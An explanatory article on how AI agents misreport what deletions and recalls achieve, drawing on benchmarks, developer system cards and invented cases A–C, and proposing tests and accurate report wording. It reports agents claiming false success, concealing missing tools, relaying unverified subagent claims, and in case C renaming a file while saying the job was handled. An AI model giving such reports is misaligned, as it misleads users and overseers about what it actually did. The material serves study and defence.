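How far a user can trust an agent that says "done" depends on the share of its success claims that are false. In tau2-bench, if the agent claimed success in all 8,146 runs that really succeeded, 616 of 8,762 success claims were false, or about 7%. The same calculation gives about 12% for airline and retail tasks alone. Most success claims in this setting are therefore true, and a user who has found her agent reliable for months may be right about ordinary tasks. But she would be wrong to extend that trust to shared messages and files if the agent can only ever delete her own copy.

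### What developers report about their own models

AI companies now look for false reports themselves and describe them in system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

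A subagent is a second agent that does part of a job for the main agent. When the main agent asks a subagent to delete a file, it gets back a sentence such as "File deleted" and may never see the tool result. If the main agent passes that sentence on, the user gets a report from an agent with less evidence than the one that made the call. The user also doesn't see any detail the subagent left out, such as its use of a "Remove" command.

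Smyth and colleagues did a further 1,200 runs with six models, requiring agents to use subagents in half of the runs and forbidding it in the other half. Agents with subagents were more likely to open every file. But when their reviews were incomplete, between 83% and 100% of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, an incomplete review was more likely to produce a misleading report with subagents than without.

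### Causes

Many researchers suspect that training leads agents to report success falsely. Developers improve a model by having people or programs grade its answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. If a grader sees only the final message, a false claim of success can score as well as a true one, and better than an honest admission of failure. OpenAI gave this explanation for the false claims its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation, along with research showing that people rate assertive answers as more factual and that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it correct more often.

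They also suggest that a model could learn to make false reports even if no grader ever rewards one. If its training tasks are so easy that it always finishes them, its claims to have finished are always true. The model may then learn to make the claim whether or not it has finished, which becomes apparent only when a task is long or tedious. Developers need graders that can see what the agent did if the first explanation is right, and training tasks that the model cannot finish if the second is.

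After the problems with o3, OpenAI tried something close to the second remedy by training a later model, GPT-5, on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported the problem when the file it had to download did not exist, which they attribute to OpenAI's measures against deception. But when the download tool was missing, it concealed the failure in 72.5% of runs. The three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench, so the training evidently did not carry over to long reviews. No one has yet run the direct test, which would be to train copies of one model with different graders and compare their reports.

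A missing tool explains an agent's failure better than it explains a false report. Ash could not delete the email because it lacked the tool to do so, and an agent connected to Gmail's server cannot take a message back from its recipients for the same reason. But agents also gave false reports on OverclaimBench, where every tool worked. When a tool is missing, an agent must either admit that it can't do what was asked or do something else instead, and many agents do something else without saying so in the report.

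There is less evidence on failures that are hard to notice, but it bears more directly on deletion. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent may not take a tool's error message seriously because it is one line of text among many and nothing stops the agent from carrying on. They did not test this by varying the message. In the browser experiment, the agent was far more honest about an obvious failure than a subtle one. An incomplete deletion, as in case A, is even harder to notice than that subtle failure, because the service returns no error.

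The user's instructions also affect how often agents conceal failures, as Guo and colleagues found in a direct comparison. Many of their tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When they dropped that requirement, the rate of concealed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A fixed format may leave an agent no way to report a failure. Software that accepts only "deleted" or "not deleted" creates the same problem, because neither answer describes a file that is gone for one person but not for five others.

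In another comparison, the three models were told not to guess and to report anything unusual, and their misreport rates fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. A one-sentence instruction like this prevents many false reports, but not enough for the user to stop checking.

### What a test of deletion reach would need

No published benchmark appears to measure whether agents correctly report the reach of a deletion, though existing ones come close. Tau2-bench checks the real state of a system, but that state covers one company's records and not what each of several people can open. OverclaimBench compares an agent's report with the files the agent read. The browser experiment included deletion, but on a page with only one user.

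A test would first need several accounts. One task could be the longer version of case A, with the agent working from the user's account. The testers would also control the accounts of Ines, the four other editors and Farid. At the start, there are nine pairs, each consisting of one copy and one person who can open it.

After the agent finishes, a program would sign in as each person and try to open each copy. The agent's log cannot replace this step. Comparing the results from before and after shows the deletion's reach, which is the list of copies each person could open before but no longer can. The Agent-Diff benchmark already scores agents by comparing the state of the software before and after a task, and a test of reach would extend the comparison to every account. For a file in Drive's trash, the program would also have to move the simulated clock forward 30 days and repeat the check.

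Next, the researchers would establish what the report leads a user to believe. They could show people the instruction and the agent's report, then ask a question like "Can Ben still open the spreadsheet?" about each person on the list, with "yes", "no" and "I can't tell" as the possible answers. The answers give the set *K* from the earlier definition, and comparing *K* with the reach shows how many pairs the report overstated or understated. An AI judge could answer these questions instead once its answers agreed with people's. It should never decide what happened to the files, because a confident message easily misled the judges in Advani's test.

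The user's purpose affects what "deleted" implies, so each task should have at least two versions, including one where the user wants a tidier list of files and one where she wants nobody to have the prices.

The test also needs tasks in which the deletion does reach everyone, such as an owner permanently deleting a file that nobody has copied. Without them, an agent could get a perfect score by adding "other people may still have copies" to every report, and users would soon learn to ignore the warning. Runs in which the agent asks a question first or never attempts the deletion should be counted separately. Baek and colleagues similarly set aside safety questions that an agent never reached, so that it could not look safe by failing early.

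To test whether agents misreport who saw a message, the researchers would have some simulated recipients open it before the agent retracts it. The service would show the agent who had read the message in only half of those runs. The researchers should score the two halves separately, because the claim "nobody saw it" contradicts the agent's evidence when the service shows who read the message, and is merely unsupported when it doesn't.

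A test also needs enough runs to compare agents. If an agent misreports half of 20 deletions, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, which is too wide a range to compare it with another agent. With 100 runs, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The simulated services must also behave like the real ones. Baek and colleagues built local copies of most of their tools but connected their agents to a real Slack workspace because they found Slack hard to reproduce. Deletion would be even harder to reproduce, because its results depend on details such as who owns a file, which version of an app a recipient has, and whether an administrator has allowed recalls from outside. If a simulated chat service always removed deleted messages from every phone, an agent that told users to expect this would pass the test but mislead users of the real service.

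## What an agent can know about who still has the content

A researcher testing deletion can sign in to every account and see who has lost access. An agent working for one user can usually see only her account, so it has to infer what happened to everyone else's copies.

### Three questions to keep apart

After a deletion, the agent needs to know whether the operation ran, which copies it removed, and who had already seen or saved the content. Good evidence on one of these questions may not help answer another. In case B, even if the agent had confirmed that the retraction ran and removed the message for everyone in the chat, it would not have known that three people had already read it.

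| Evidence | Did the operation run? | Which copies did it remove? | Who had seen or saved the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Usually shows that the service accepted the call | Only what the service promises for that call | Nothing |
| Second look from the user's account | Shows whether the object has gone from there | The user's own copy | Nothing |
| Second look from a recipient's account | Shows whether the object has gone from there | That recipient's copy, in the place checked | Nothing |
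| Outlook's recall report | Shows that the recall started | A status for each recipient's mailbox | Nothing |
| Read receipts | Nothing | Nothing | Who opened the message, if receipts are on |
| File activity log | May record the deletion | May reveal duplicates and downloads that survive | Who opened the file, if the service records it |

The agent has to collect some of this evidence before it deletes anything. The email with the salary table lists its recipients, and the agent may lose that list if it permanently deletes the email first. A chat app may also stop showing who read a message once the message is deleted.

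### Why "ok" can carry no information

A retraction can fail without the sender finding out. In 2017, MacRumors reported that WhatsApp does not notify users when a request to delete a message for everyone fails. *How to delete WhatsApp messages (for everyone or just you)*, a more recent guide by the software vendor Dealism, gives the same rule. Dealism may have copied it from an old help page, so the guide is weak evidence about the current app. Until WhatsApp documents a failure notice, an agent has no grounds for assuming that a deletion worked because no notice appeared.

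A retraction can fail silently because each member's phone stores its own copy of the chat, and the app on each phone has to carry out the request to delete the message. The sender's app can confirm that it sent the request, but it can't confirm that another phone deleted the message unless that phone reports back, so an "ok" may mean only that the request was sent.

Administrators of Microsoft's mail service can look up a recall in message trace, a tool that records what happened to each email. According to Microsoft, a completed recall request has the status "Failed" whether or not the recall worked, because the status describes the delivery of the request itself, which the service drops when it has finished. The result of the recall appears in a separate detail field. An agent that read only the status would report every completed recall as a failure.

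Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a reply like this is no help. Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that a retraction removed the message from one recipient's phone, and the service returns "ok" whether it did or not. (All the rates in this section's calculations are invented.) Then:

P(removed | "ok") = (0.90 × 1) / (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.90

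The "ok" reply shows that the call ran, which would matter if the agent had written "Deleted" without calling a tool. It doesn't show whether the message left the phone, so the agent is exactly as confident about that as it was before the reply.

Now suppose someone looks from the recipient's account and finds no message. Such a check finds nothing in 99% of successful removals and in 5% of failures, perhaps because it overlooked a folder:

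P(removed | nothing found) = (0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.891 / 0.896 ≈ 0.994

The check helps because not finding the message is about 20 times as likely after a successful removal as after a failed one. If the check had found the message, the probability of removal would have dropped to about 0.09. It would not have dropped to zero because the message still appears after 1% of successful removals, for example on a phone that is slow to update.

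These figures are for one recipient. If a message went to eight people and each removal had an independent 0.90 chance of working, the chance that all eight worked would be about 0.43. Checking one account and finding no copy would raise that only to 0.48, while finding no copy in any of the eight would raise it to about 0.96. Failures are not always independent. A fault in the service might affect every phone, in which case one check would be good evidence about the rest, whereas an outdated app affects only the phone it is on.

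### Where the second look comes from

An agent can easily check its own user's account, but that check often has the same weakness as "ok". When an iPhone user unsends a message to someone with old software, the message disappears from her screen but stays on the recipient's phone. Her screen looks the same whether the unsend worked or failed in this way, so checking it would leave the agent's estimate at 0.90.

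Checking the user's account is still worthwhile because it catches a deletion that never happened and may reveal that a deletion did not reach other people. If the agent in case A had first opened the spreadsheet's sharing list, it could have worked out that five other people would keep their access. It is often easier for an agent to establish that a deletion missed someone than that it reached everyone.

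An agent normally has no access to a recipient's account and should not try to get it. The user can ask a colleague to look instead, but the answer covers only the place the colleague checks. For example, some iPhones kept a picture among the owner's photos after WhatsApp had removed it from the chat. When the researcher who found this contacted WhatsApp, a spokesperson suggested that the delete feature did not guarantee that media files would be deleted, according to The Next Web. The Hacker News (2019) described a similar flaw, since fixed, in the messaging app Telegram, which removed shared images from the chat but left them in a folder on the recipient's device. In both cases, a colleague who checked the chat would have found nothing, so the 5% in the calculation would have been close to 100% for this type of failure.

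The answer can also change after the check, because a colleague may later lose access to a file in its owner's trash or an email that Outlook is still trying to recall.

### Outlook's recall report

Outlook gives the sender better evidence about other people's copies than the chat apps do. According to Microsoft, a notification with a link to a status report usually arrives within 30 seconds after the sender asks for a recall. The report lists the recall as Recalled, Pending or Failed for each recipient. These statuses can take five minutes to appear for a message with up to a few hundred recipients, and half an hour or more for one with tens of thousands.

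An agent that writes to the user as soon as it has requested the recall therefore knows only that it made the request. The status can stay "pending" for up to a day, and an agent that reports this as "recalled" would be guessing.

The agent may not be able to open the recall report, because the results are on a web page that requires the sender's login. Microsoft warns that sharing the link will not work. An agent whose tools only read and send mail could find the notification but not the recall statuses. Someone who recalls a message from a shared mailbox has a similar problem, because she cannot sign in as the shared account. In either case, the user or an administrator has to look up the result.

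A status of "Recalled" does not show whether the recipient had already read the message. The recall report does not include when anyone read the message, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's support forum. An administrator can have the service notify recipients when it recalls a message they had read, but according to the same answer, this setting does not change what the sender sees. The report also does not track copies that a recipient forwarded by hand.

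The report may also occasionally list a successful recall as a failure. A user commenting on a post by Microsoft's engineers said that an email disappeared from a colleague's inbox after a recall, though the report listed the recall as unsuccessful. This is one person's account, and the colleague may have had the email somewhere else. If the recall had worked, an agent that repeated the report would have understated the recall's reach.

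### Read receipts

Read receipts are the main evidence about who has seen a message. WhatsApp's *How to check read receipts* explains that one check mark means the app sent the message, two mean it reached the recipient's phone or another linked device, and two blue ones mean the recipient has read it.

In a group, the marks turn blue only when everyone has read the message. An agent that took grey marks to mean "unread" could tell the user that nobody had seen a message that eight of nine recipients had read. The "Message info" screen avoids this because it shows delivery and reading separately for each member.

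A read receipt is better evidence when it appears than when it is missing. If WhatsApp marks a message as read, someone has almost certainly opened it on the recipient's device. If the receipt is missing, the recipient may not have opened the conversation, but WhatsApp also lists connection problems, a wrong date or time on either phone, and either person having turned receipts off. A user who turns off her own receipts also cannot see other people's in individual chats. Nobody can turn receipts off in WhatsApp group chats.

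Other apps give each member more control over read receipts. AARP, an American organisation for older people, notes in its guide to Google's Messages app that users can turn on read receipts only for themselves. An agent in such an app may see a receipt from one member but none from another who has also read the message.

An agent can also destroy this evidence by editing the message. WhatsApp resets the receipts after an edit so that the sender can see who has read the new version. If the agent in case B replaced the sentence about the applicant's health with a full stop and then checked the receipts, they might show no readers even if members had read the original sentence. The agent should check the receipts before it changes anything, but as close to the retraction as possible, because another member could open the chat in between.

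### File activity logs

Some file services log what people do with a file, but the details recorded depend on the service and the type of account. Many logs record edits and changes to sharing, while fewer record each time someone opens or downloads the file. The agent may also lack permission to read the log if its user does not own the file.

In the longer version of case A, a detailed log could show that Ben made a duplicate, that Carla downloaded the spreadsheet and that Ewa never opened it. The agent could then tell the user that a copy had probably survived on Carla's laptop, though she might have deleted it since. The log would show nothing about Farid, because Dev emailed him the attachment. At most, it would show that Dev had downloaded the file.

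A missing log entry is weak evidence that an event didn't happen unless the agent knows that the service records that kind of event. For example, Microsoft does not record recalls in its mailbox audit logs, so an administrator who searched them for a recall would find nothing, even if the recall had removed the message from every mailbox.

### What leaves no trace

People can see or save a message in several ways that the sender can't see in any receipt or log. Truță's *WhatsApp "Delete for Everyone" feature potentially puts user privacy at risk* (2019, updated by Bitdefender in July 2026) lists screenshots, downloaded media, chat backups and notification previews. Some phones also keep a notification history, where a recipient can read a message's text after the sender has retracted it.

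Previews are the hardest of these for an agent to deal with, because they make the evidence it does have less reliable. On WhatsApp's help page, "delivered" means that the recipient has not seen the message. But someone can read a short message on a locked screen without opening the chat, and the app would still show it as delivered. The user's message about the applicant's health could easily fit in a preview.

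SoftwareHow, a website of software guides, notes that WhatsApp does not notify the sender when a recipient takes a screenshot. WhatsApp also does not notify her if a recipient restores the message from a backup made before the retraction. The restored message stays in the chat because the earlier retraction does not apply to it. A retraction that worked at first could therefore be partly undone days later, and nothing in the sender's account would show it.

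An agent can learn even less about who has the content outside the app. A member may have read the message aloud, shown the phone to a friend or photographed the screen with another phone. The three people in case B also remember what they read. An agent could search every account in the group and find none of this.

### The chance that nobody else saw it

Suppose the chat in case B had only eight recipients and used an app that lets members hide their read receipts in groups. Before retracting the message, the agent checks the receipts. Three people have read it. Two hide their receipts, and the agent gives each a 0.5 chance of having read it. The other three have not opened it, but each has a 0.2 chance of having seen a preview.

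"Nobody saw it" is false, because three people did. The agent might still hope to tell the user that nobody else did. If the five remaining people are independent of one another, the chance of that is:

0.5² × 0.8³ = 0.25 × 0.512 = 0.128, or about 0.13

The chance that at least one more person has seen the message is about 87%. On average, 1.6 of the five have seen it.

The five people's chances of seeing the message may not be independent. If it arrived during a meeting, for example, perhaps all of them were looking at their phones or none of them were. But the chance that none of the five saw it can't exceed the chance that any particular one of them didn't, so it is at most 0.5 however their habits are related. Even if the agent could rule out previews completely, the chance would still be only 0.25 because of the two hidden receipts.

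An agent needs strong evidence about every member of a group before it can give an assurance about the whole group. For example, to be 95% confident that none of five people had seen a message, it would have to be about 99% confident about each of them.

### Calibration and reach

A calibrated report states a level of confidence that matches the agent's evidence. One way to measure this is to collect many deletions that an agent reported with 90% confidence and count how many did what the agent claimed. If the agent is calibrated, about 90 in every 100 will have done so.

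An agent's confidence can be calibrated on average and still be unhelpful. Suppose an agent retracts 100 messages. Eighty are in groups where everyone has the latest app, and 99% of those retractions reach every phone. The other 20 are in groups where someone's app is out of date, and only 54% of those reach every phone. About 90 of the 100 succeed overall, so an agent that claims 90% confidence each time is calibrated on average, but it makes users in the second kind of group far too confident. If the agent can see which groups have an outdated app, it should report a separate confidence level for each kind of group.

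An agent also has to state its confidence in each claim separately. In the smaller version of case B, it might be 99% sure that the message has left the chat but only 13% sure that nobody else saw it. Saying "I'm fairly confident that's taken care of" would understate its confidence in the first claim and greatly overstate its confidence in the second.

An agent cannot learn from experience how often deletions succeed if the service doesn't report failures. When a message stays on someone's phone but the service returns "ok", the agent records a success. Developers would have to measure success rates with test accounts on each service. They could start with Microsoft's success rate for Outlook recalls among its own employees.

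### When a speaker may say "nobody saw it"

The calculations don't show how much evidence an agent needs before it makes a flat statement. Philosophers have debated the same question about people. PhilPapers' guide to the debate, *Norms of Assertion*, describes a widely defended answer, the knowledge norm, which says that a person should assert something only if she knows it. Timothy Williamson is its best-known defender.

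One argument for the norm is that "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong, even though both halves could be true. If asserting something requires knowing it, the speaker admits in the second half to having had no right to assert the first. A listener can also challenge almost any statement by asking, "How do you know?", and a speaker who has no answer is expected to back down.

Another argument comes from lotteries. Suppose someone holds one of a million tickets, and a friend who has not seen the result says, "Your ticket didn't win." The friend is almost certainly right, but he shouldn't have said so, because he was only going by the odds. He could properly have said that the ticket had almost no chance of winning.

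Rival accounts of assertion require less than knowledge. Under an evidence-based norm, a speaker needs good reasons to believe what she says, and she does nothing wrong if it turns out to be false. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, argues that the knowledge norm is mistaken and defends justification as the standard.

The table applies both norms to an agent that retracts a message from a group and reports, "Nobody saw it."

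| What the agent had to go on | What had happened | Knowledge norm | Evidence-based norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts from three readers | Three people had read it | Broken | Broken |
| Nothing about readers | Nobody had seen it | Broken | Broken |
| The general fact that people rarely read a message within ten seconds | Nobody had seen it | Broken | Disputed |
| A record that the message had reached no phone | Nobody had seen it | Met | Met |
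| The same record, wrong because of a fault | One person had read it | Broken | Met |

The verdict on case B is the same under each norm. If the agent had seen the receipts, it had evidence that its statement was false, and if it hadn't looked at them, it had no evidence.

The knowledge norm and the evidence-based norm give different results when the agent relies on the faulty record. The agent broke the knowledge norm because what it said was false, and nobody can know something false, though Williamson's supporters could say that it had a good excuse. It needs no excuse under the evidence-based norm, because the record supported what it said.

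The ten-second case is like the lottery. The agent may be right 95% of the time, but it has learned nothing about this particular message. The knowledge norm is the better standard here because a user who reads "Nobody saw it" will assume that the agent looked. The agent could convey the same information without misleading her by saying that the message was up for only ten seconds and that it did not check who had read it.

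While it is working, though, an agent can apply only something like the evidence-based norm. It can check whether its log supports a sentence, but it has no further way to check that the sentence is true. This norm also avoids the dispute over whether a language model can know or believe anything. Researchers who control all the accounts can apply the stricter standard afterwards. The two standards need not conflict, since many philosophers have dropped Williamson's assumption that assertion has only one norm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

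Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, reports that all sides also accept that more important considerations can override norms of assertion, for example when someone's life is at stake. False comfort would deprive the user in case B of her chance to speak to the three readers, though a developer might argue that an agent should reassure a user who is upset about what she posted.

### Whether an agent could ever say "deleted"

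An agent can never be certain what is on other people's phones or in their memories. If it is allowed to state only what it has established, it seems it could never tell a user that something is deleted.

Neither norm requires certainty, however. People know many things that they could conceivably be wrong about, such as where they left their car. If an agent permanently deletes an email from the user's mailbox, then searches for it and finds nothing, it has enough evidence to say that the email is no longer there, despite the remote chance that the search tool is broken.

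An agent can limit its claim about a deletion to what its evidence supports. If a recall report shows that Outlook removed a message from seven of eight mailboxes, the agent has good evidence for saying exactly that, but almost none for saying "It's gone," which covers every copy anywhere.

The narrower claim about mailboxes may not satisfy the user, who wanted the message gone because she was worried about people reading it. But the agent doesn't know who can still read it, and a wider claim would hide that from her. If the agent also tells her what it couldn't check, she can ask the eighth recipient herself.

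An agent can also be too cautious. If an owner permanently deletes a Drive file, and the agent has confirmed from the sharing list that she never shared it, the agent has no reason to warn her that colleagues may still be able to open it. That warning would be as badly calibrated as "nobody will see it", because it would leave her less confident than the evidence allows.

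## What an accurate deletion report says

A deletion report should give the user the information she needs to decide what to do next. An agent can report only what its evidence supports and still leave that information out. For example, if a user wanted the project team to no longer have a salary table, "The call to trash_message succeeded" is true but gives her nothing she can act on.

### Working back from the next decision

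The user needs different facts depending on what she does after the agent finishes. She may do nothing more, ask someone to delete a copy, talk to people who have read the content, or undo the deletion.

| What the user has to decide | What she needs from the report |
|---|---|
| Whether the job is finished | What the agent did, and for whom the object is gone |
| Whom to ask for further deletions | Who can still open it, and who has the power to remove it |
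| Whom to talk to | Who has already seen it, if the agent knows |
| Whether to look into it herself | What the agent did not check |
| Whether to undo the deletion | Whether she can restore the object, and until when |

The agent can leave out anything that would not affect these decisions, such as the message's identifier.

The deadline for undoing a deletion is easy to overlook. *ExD* (Ramokapane and Rashid, 2023), a paper on how services should explain deletion, describes a Dropbox user who lost 8,343 photos and videos in 2014. He was trying to stop some folders syncing to his computer when the Dropbox program crashed. When it restarted, it treated the files as deleted and removed them from the server. He noticed two months later, too late for Dropbox to restore most of them. If a message on the first day had told him how many files were deleted and the last date for restoring them, he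 could have recovered them in time.

Some services count files in the trash towards the user's storage limit, so someone deleting files to free up space also needs to know that moving them to the trash hasn't freed any.

### Three reports rewritten

In a third invented case, C, a user asks an agent to delete an interview recording from a folder she shares with eleven colleagues. The agent has tools to list, read and rename files, but none to delete them. It adds "old" to the file's name and reports that it has dealt with the recording.

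| Case | Misleading report | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Deleted." | "I took the spreadsheet off your Drive, but Ines owns it, and she and four other people can still open it. Only Ines can delete it for everyone. Shall I ask her to, and ask the others to delete any copies they've made?" |
| B | "It's gone, nobody will see it." | "I retracted the message, so it should be gone from everyone's chat, but Omar, Lucy and Sam had already read it. Others may have seen it in a notification. You may want to ask those three not to repeat it." |
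| C | "I've taken care of the recording." | "I couldn't delete the recording, because I have no tool for deleting files. I haven't changed anything, and all twelve of you can still open it. You could delete it yourself or ask the folder's owner to." |

In case B, the agent writes "should be gone" because it can't see the other members' phones. It got the three names from the read receipts, which it checked before retracting the message. If it hadn't checked them, an accurate report would be: "I retracted the message, so it should be gone from everyone's chat. I didn't check whether anyone had read it before then, so it's safest to assume that some people had."

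The accurate report in case C says that the agent left the recording alone. Renaming it would have made it harder for colleagues to find but wouldn't have stopped anyone from opening it. If the agent had renamed it, the report would have to mention that so the user could change the name back.

Qualifications can hide a real success if the agent hedges everything. A user who reads "The file may have been removed, although copies could exist" can't tell whether the agent did anything. Only uncertain claims need words like "should" and "may". The accurate report in case A states the removal without hedging, because the agent is sure of it, and states the limit the same way.

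If the owner never shared the file, the agent can simply write, "I permanently deleted the file. Nobody else had access to it." The second sentence gives the owner a reason to stop thinking about the file.

### Stating the limits before acting

It is most useful to tell the user the limits of a deletion beforehand, while she can still choose what to do. Before deleting the email with the salary table, the agent could write, "I can remove this from your own mailbox, but I can't take it back from the team. Do you still want me to?" She might decide to keep the email, because it lists the recipients, and write to them instead. Asking first also prevents mistakes that a later report can't fix, such as choosing "Delete for me" in WhatsApp and losing the chance to delete the message for everyone.

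Users would soon tire of an agent that asked before every deletion. It needs to ask only if the request could mean two things with different results, it can't tell which one the user wants, and waiting does little harm. In case B, waiting does harm, because more members may read about the applicant's health before the user answers. The agent should retract the message at once and explain afterwards. If that was a mistake, the user can post the message again. If an unclear request could mean permanently deleting a team's only copy of a file, the agent should ask first, because waiting does little harm and the deletion may be irreversible.

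Agent software already has ways to ask such a question. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show her what they are about to send. A prompt that read "Remove from your Drive (five other people keep access)" would show her the deletion's limit before she approves it. The specification also allows a server to request more input before it completes a tool call. When someone who isn't the owner asks to delete a file, a file service could use this to offer to remove the file from her list or contact the owner.

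### Correcting an earlier report

Some results arrive after the agent has reported. Outlook can take a day to finish a recall, so the first report should describe only the request: "I've asked Outlook to recall the email from all eight people. I don't know yet whether it worked, and I'll check again tomorrow." Many agents run only when the user writes to them, so they could not keep the promise to check again. These agents should instead tell the user where the results will appear and when to look.

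Suppose the agent has already told her that the recall worked, and the status for one recipient turns out to be "Failed". It could write, "I told you yesterday that the email was gone from all eight mailboxes. That was wrong. Sam still has it, so you may want to ask him to delete it." The correction repeats the earlier claim because she may have acted on it, for instance by telling a client that nobody had the email any more. A user who had stopped checking the status line wouldn't notice it change from "recalled" to "failed". The agent should also correct any notes or messages in which it repeated the claim, as Ash would have needed to do after its post about the "nuclear" option.

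Evidence that a deletion report was wrong can emerge years later. In 2017, Dropbox users found that files they had deleted, some more than six years earlier, had returned to their accounts. According to Ramokapane and Rashid, Dropbox explained that a bug had kept some files on its servers and that it had accidentally restored them while fixing the bug. An assistant that told a user in 2011 that her files were permanently deleted might have had good evidence from Dropbox's stated policy. By 2017 she needed a correction, but only Dropbox had the information to write it.

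### Explainable deletion

Ramokapane and Rashid propose "explainable deletion", in which services explain how they delete data in terms their users can act on. Ramokapane and Rashid sort this information into six questions, which also work as a checklist for an agent's report.

| Question | What the explanation covers | In case A |
|---|---|---|
| What | Which data the system can delete, will delete or has deleted | The price spreadsheet |
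| How | The method, and whether anyone can reverse it | The agent took it off the user's list |
| When | When the deletion happens and how long the service keeps the data | At once for the user's list; no date for the original |
| Who | Who may delete the data and who has to carry it out | Only Ines can delete it for everyone |
| Where | Where to find the controls and the deleted data | The original is still in Ines's Drive |
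| Why | Why the system behaves as it does | Drive lets only the owner delete a file |

An agent could answer all six questions this way and still not mention that Ben, Carla, Dev and Ewa can open the file. Under "who", Ramokapane and Rashid include the people with authority over a deletion, but not the people who keep access after it. They come closest under "why", where their example is explaining why other users can still interact with a deleted social media post. For shared objects, the answer to "who" also needs to include the people who still have the object.

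They advise designers to tailor an explanation to its audience, leave out what people already know, and let them ask for more, so not every explanation has to answer all six questions. Their example is a set of short explanations for someone about to delete a cloud storage account.

Ramokapane and Rashid argued for the scheme from earlier research and did not test it on users. They warn that extra information might overwhelm people, that learning what a service does not delete might make people distrust it, and that a simple explanation might be less correct than a technical one. According to kolaking, in *What really happens to your data when you click ‘delete’?*, no service has yet adopted explainable deletion. *Explaining Data Deletion* (2025), a thesis from Finland, develops the idea further for requests under the European right to be forgotten.

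### What people asked to know

The 2022 study of deletion preferences gives some evidence about which facts people want. Ramokapane and colleagues held sessions of about an hour with 20 cloud storage users, in four groups of five. Each group sorted kinds of data by importance and sensitivity, then decided how it would want a service to delete them.

The researchers first had people sort household rubbish, such as an old bank statement and a milk carton, into pictures of a fireplace, a shredder and three bins, to get them thinking about different kinds of deletion. For each kind of data, the groups then chose either to keep it or to delete it in one of four ways: complete removal, partial removal, removal from view only, or removal after a period in the trash.

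The four groups often disagreed. All had classed photos of friends as important but not very sensitive, yet each chose a different way to delete them from a personal account. The groups did not always want the most thorough deletion for sensitive data, and two wanted unimportant data such as meme videos completely removed because they would never need it again.

For a folder shared with family, the groups mostly preferred to keep files or delete them in a way that allowed recovery. People were more willing to delete a file completely if they had uploaded it themselves or if few others shared the folder. One participant said that in a folder with twelve members, "You just delete to hide it from everyone", and bring the file back if anyone notices. If an agent deleted the file, that participant would need to know at once whether it was recoverable, and would be dismayed to hear that it wasn't.

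In the last task, each group sorted 23 labels by how important the information was, when people should get it and where they should find it. A group could choose more than one time.

| Information | Groups that called it critical | When the groups wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access to deleted data | 4 of 4 | Before (3), after (1) |
| How deletion from shared folders works, such as who can delete | 4 of 4 | Before (2), during (3) |
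| How far the deletion goes, such as complete or partial | 3 of 4 | Before (3), during (2) |
| Whether data is recoverable after it leaves the trash | 3 of 4 | Before (1), during (3) |
| How long complete deletion takes | 3 of 4 | Before (3), after (1) |
| How the service stores data | 0 of 4 | Before (4) |

An agent that reports only "Deleted" does not answer questions similar to the two items about access that every group called critical. The groups wanted most of this information before or during a deletion, which supports stating the limits early. One participant said, "Information should just be there at the right time." Ramokapane and colleagues also concluded that people want to know afterwards whether a deletion succeeded and what that means for the data. They suggest a summary of past deletions that shows what a user deleted, how, and whether she can recover it.

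Four groups are too few to show how common these preferences are. The researchers also chose people partly because they were interested in deletion or had trouble with it, and asked them about storage companies, not AI agents. "Who has access to deleted data" could mean the company's staff as well as colleagues.

All four groups expected to look in a privacy policy to find out who has access to deleted data. One participant said, "I know we put this under privacy policies. But I don't read them." An agent can instead put this information in a reply that the user is going to read anyway.

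The user will read the report only if it is short. Participants said that too much information in one place would overwhelm them, and people are known to skip long warnings. Ramokapane and colleagues suggest separating what someone needs to make a decision from what they can look up later. In case A, the agent can tell the user in one sentence that five people still have the file, and explain how ownership works in Drive only if she asks. Naming places also helps. Murillo and colleagues concluded that explaining deletion through components such as servers or "the cloud" was promising. An agent's report would name "your mailbox" and "the team's mailboxes", which takes fewer words than a general warning about copies.

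### What tool builders can supply

An agent can write an accurate deletion report only if its tools give it the facts, and many tools give it very few. In Slack's documentation, the typical reply to a successful deletion contains "ok", the channel and the message's timestamp. A Slack tool for agents, described in Glama's *delete_message*, returns the same three items, but its code copies the channel and timestamp from the agent's request, so only the "ok" is new information.

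Telegram, a messaging app, provides more information, but mostly before the deletion. According to Telegram's *deleteMessages Class Reference*, an app can look up whether a message "can be deleted only for self" or "can be deleted for all users". An agent with access to these two properties could tell its user in advance how far a deletion can reach. The deletion call has an option named "revoke", which deletes the messages for all members of the chat. The call returns only "Ok", whether or not the agent uses this option.

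This design can cause errors in both directions. Telegram's *messages.deleteMessages* documents the underlying network call, where the revoke flag is optional, so an agent that omits it may hide a message it was supposed to retract. In supergroups, channels and secret chats, the app-level option is always on. An agent that meant to remove a message only from its user's view would therefore delete it for everyone, and would misreport the result if it relied on the setting it had chosen.

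Separate tools would make such mistakes less likely. If one tool is called "hide_message_for_me" and another "delete_message_for_everyone", the agent has to choose between them, as a WhatsApp user does. The model can also use the tool's name to report the scope of the deletion. If the user lacks permission to delete a file, a delete tool should return an error instead of quietly removing the file from the user's list. The error could read "Only the owner can delete this file; use hide_file to remove it from your list", which would fit the Model Context Protocol specification's existing call for errors that a model can act on.

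The protocol's standard labels for tools don't show whether a deletion affects one person or several. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post about these labels, lists four hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A tool that removes a file from one person's list could carry the same hints as a tool that destroys the file for six people.

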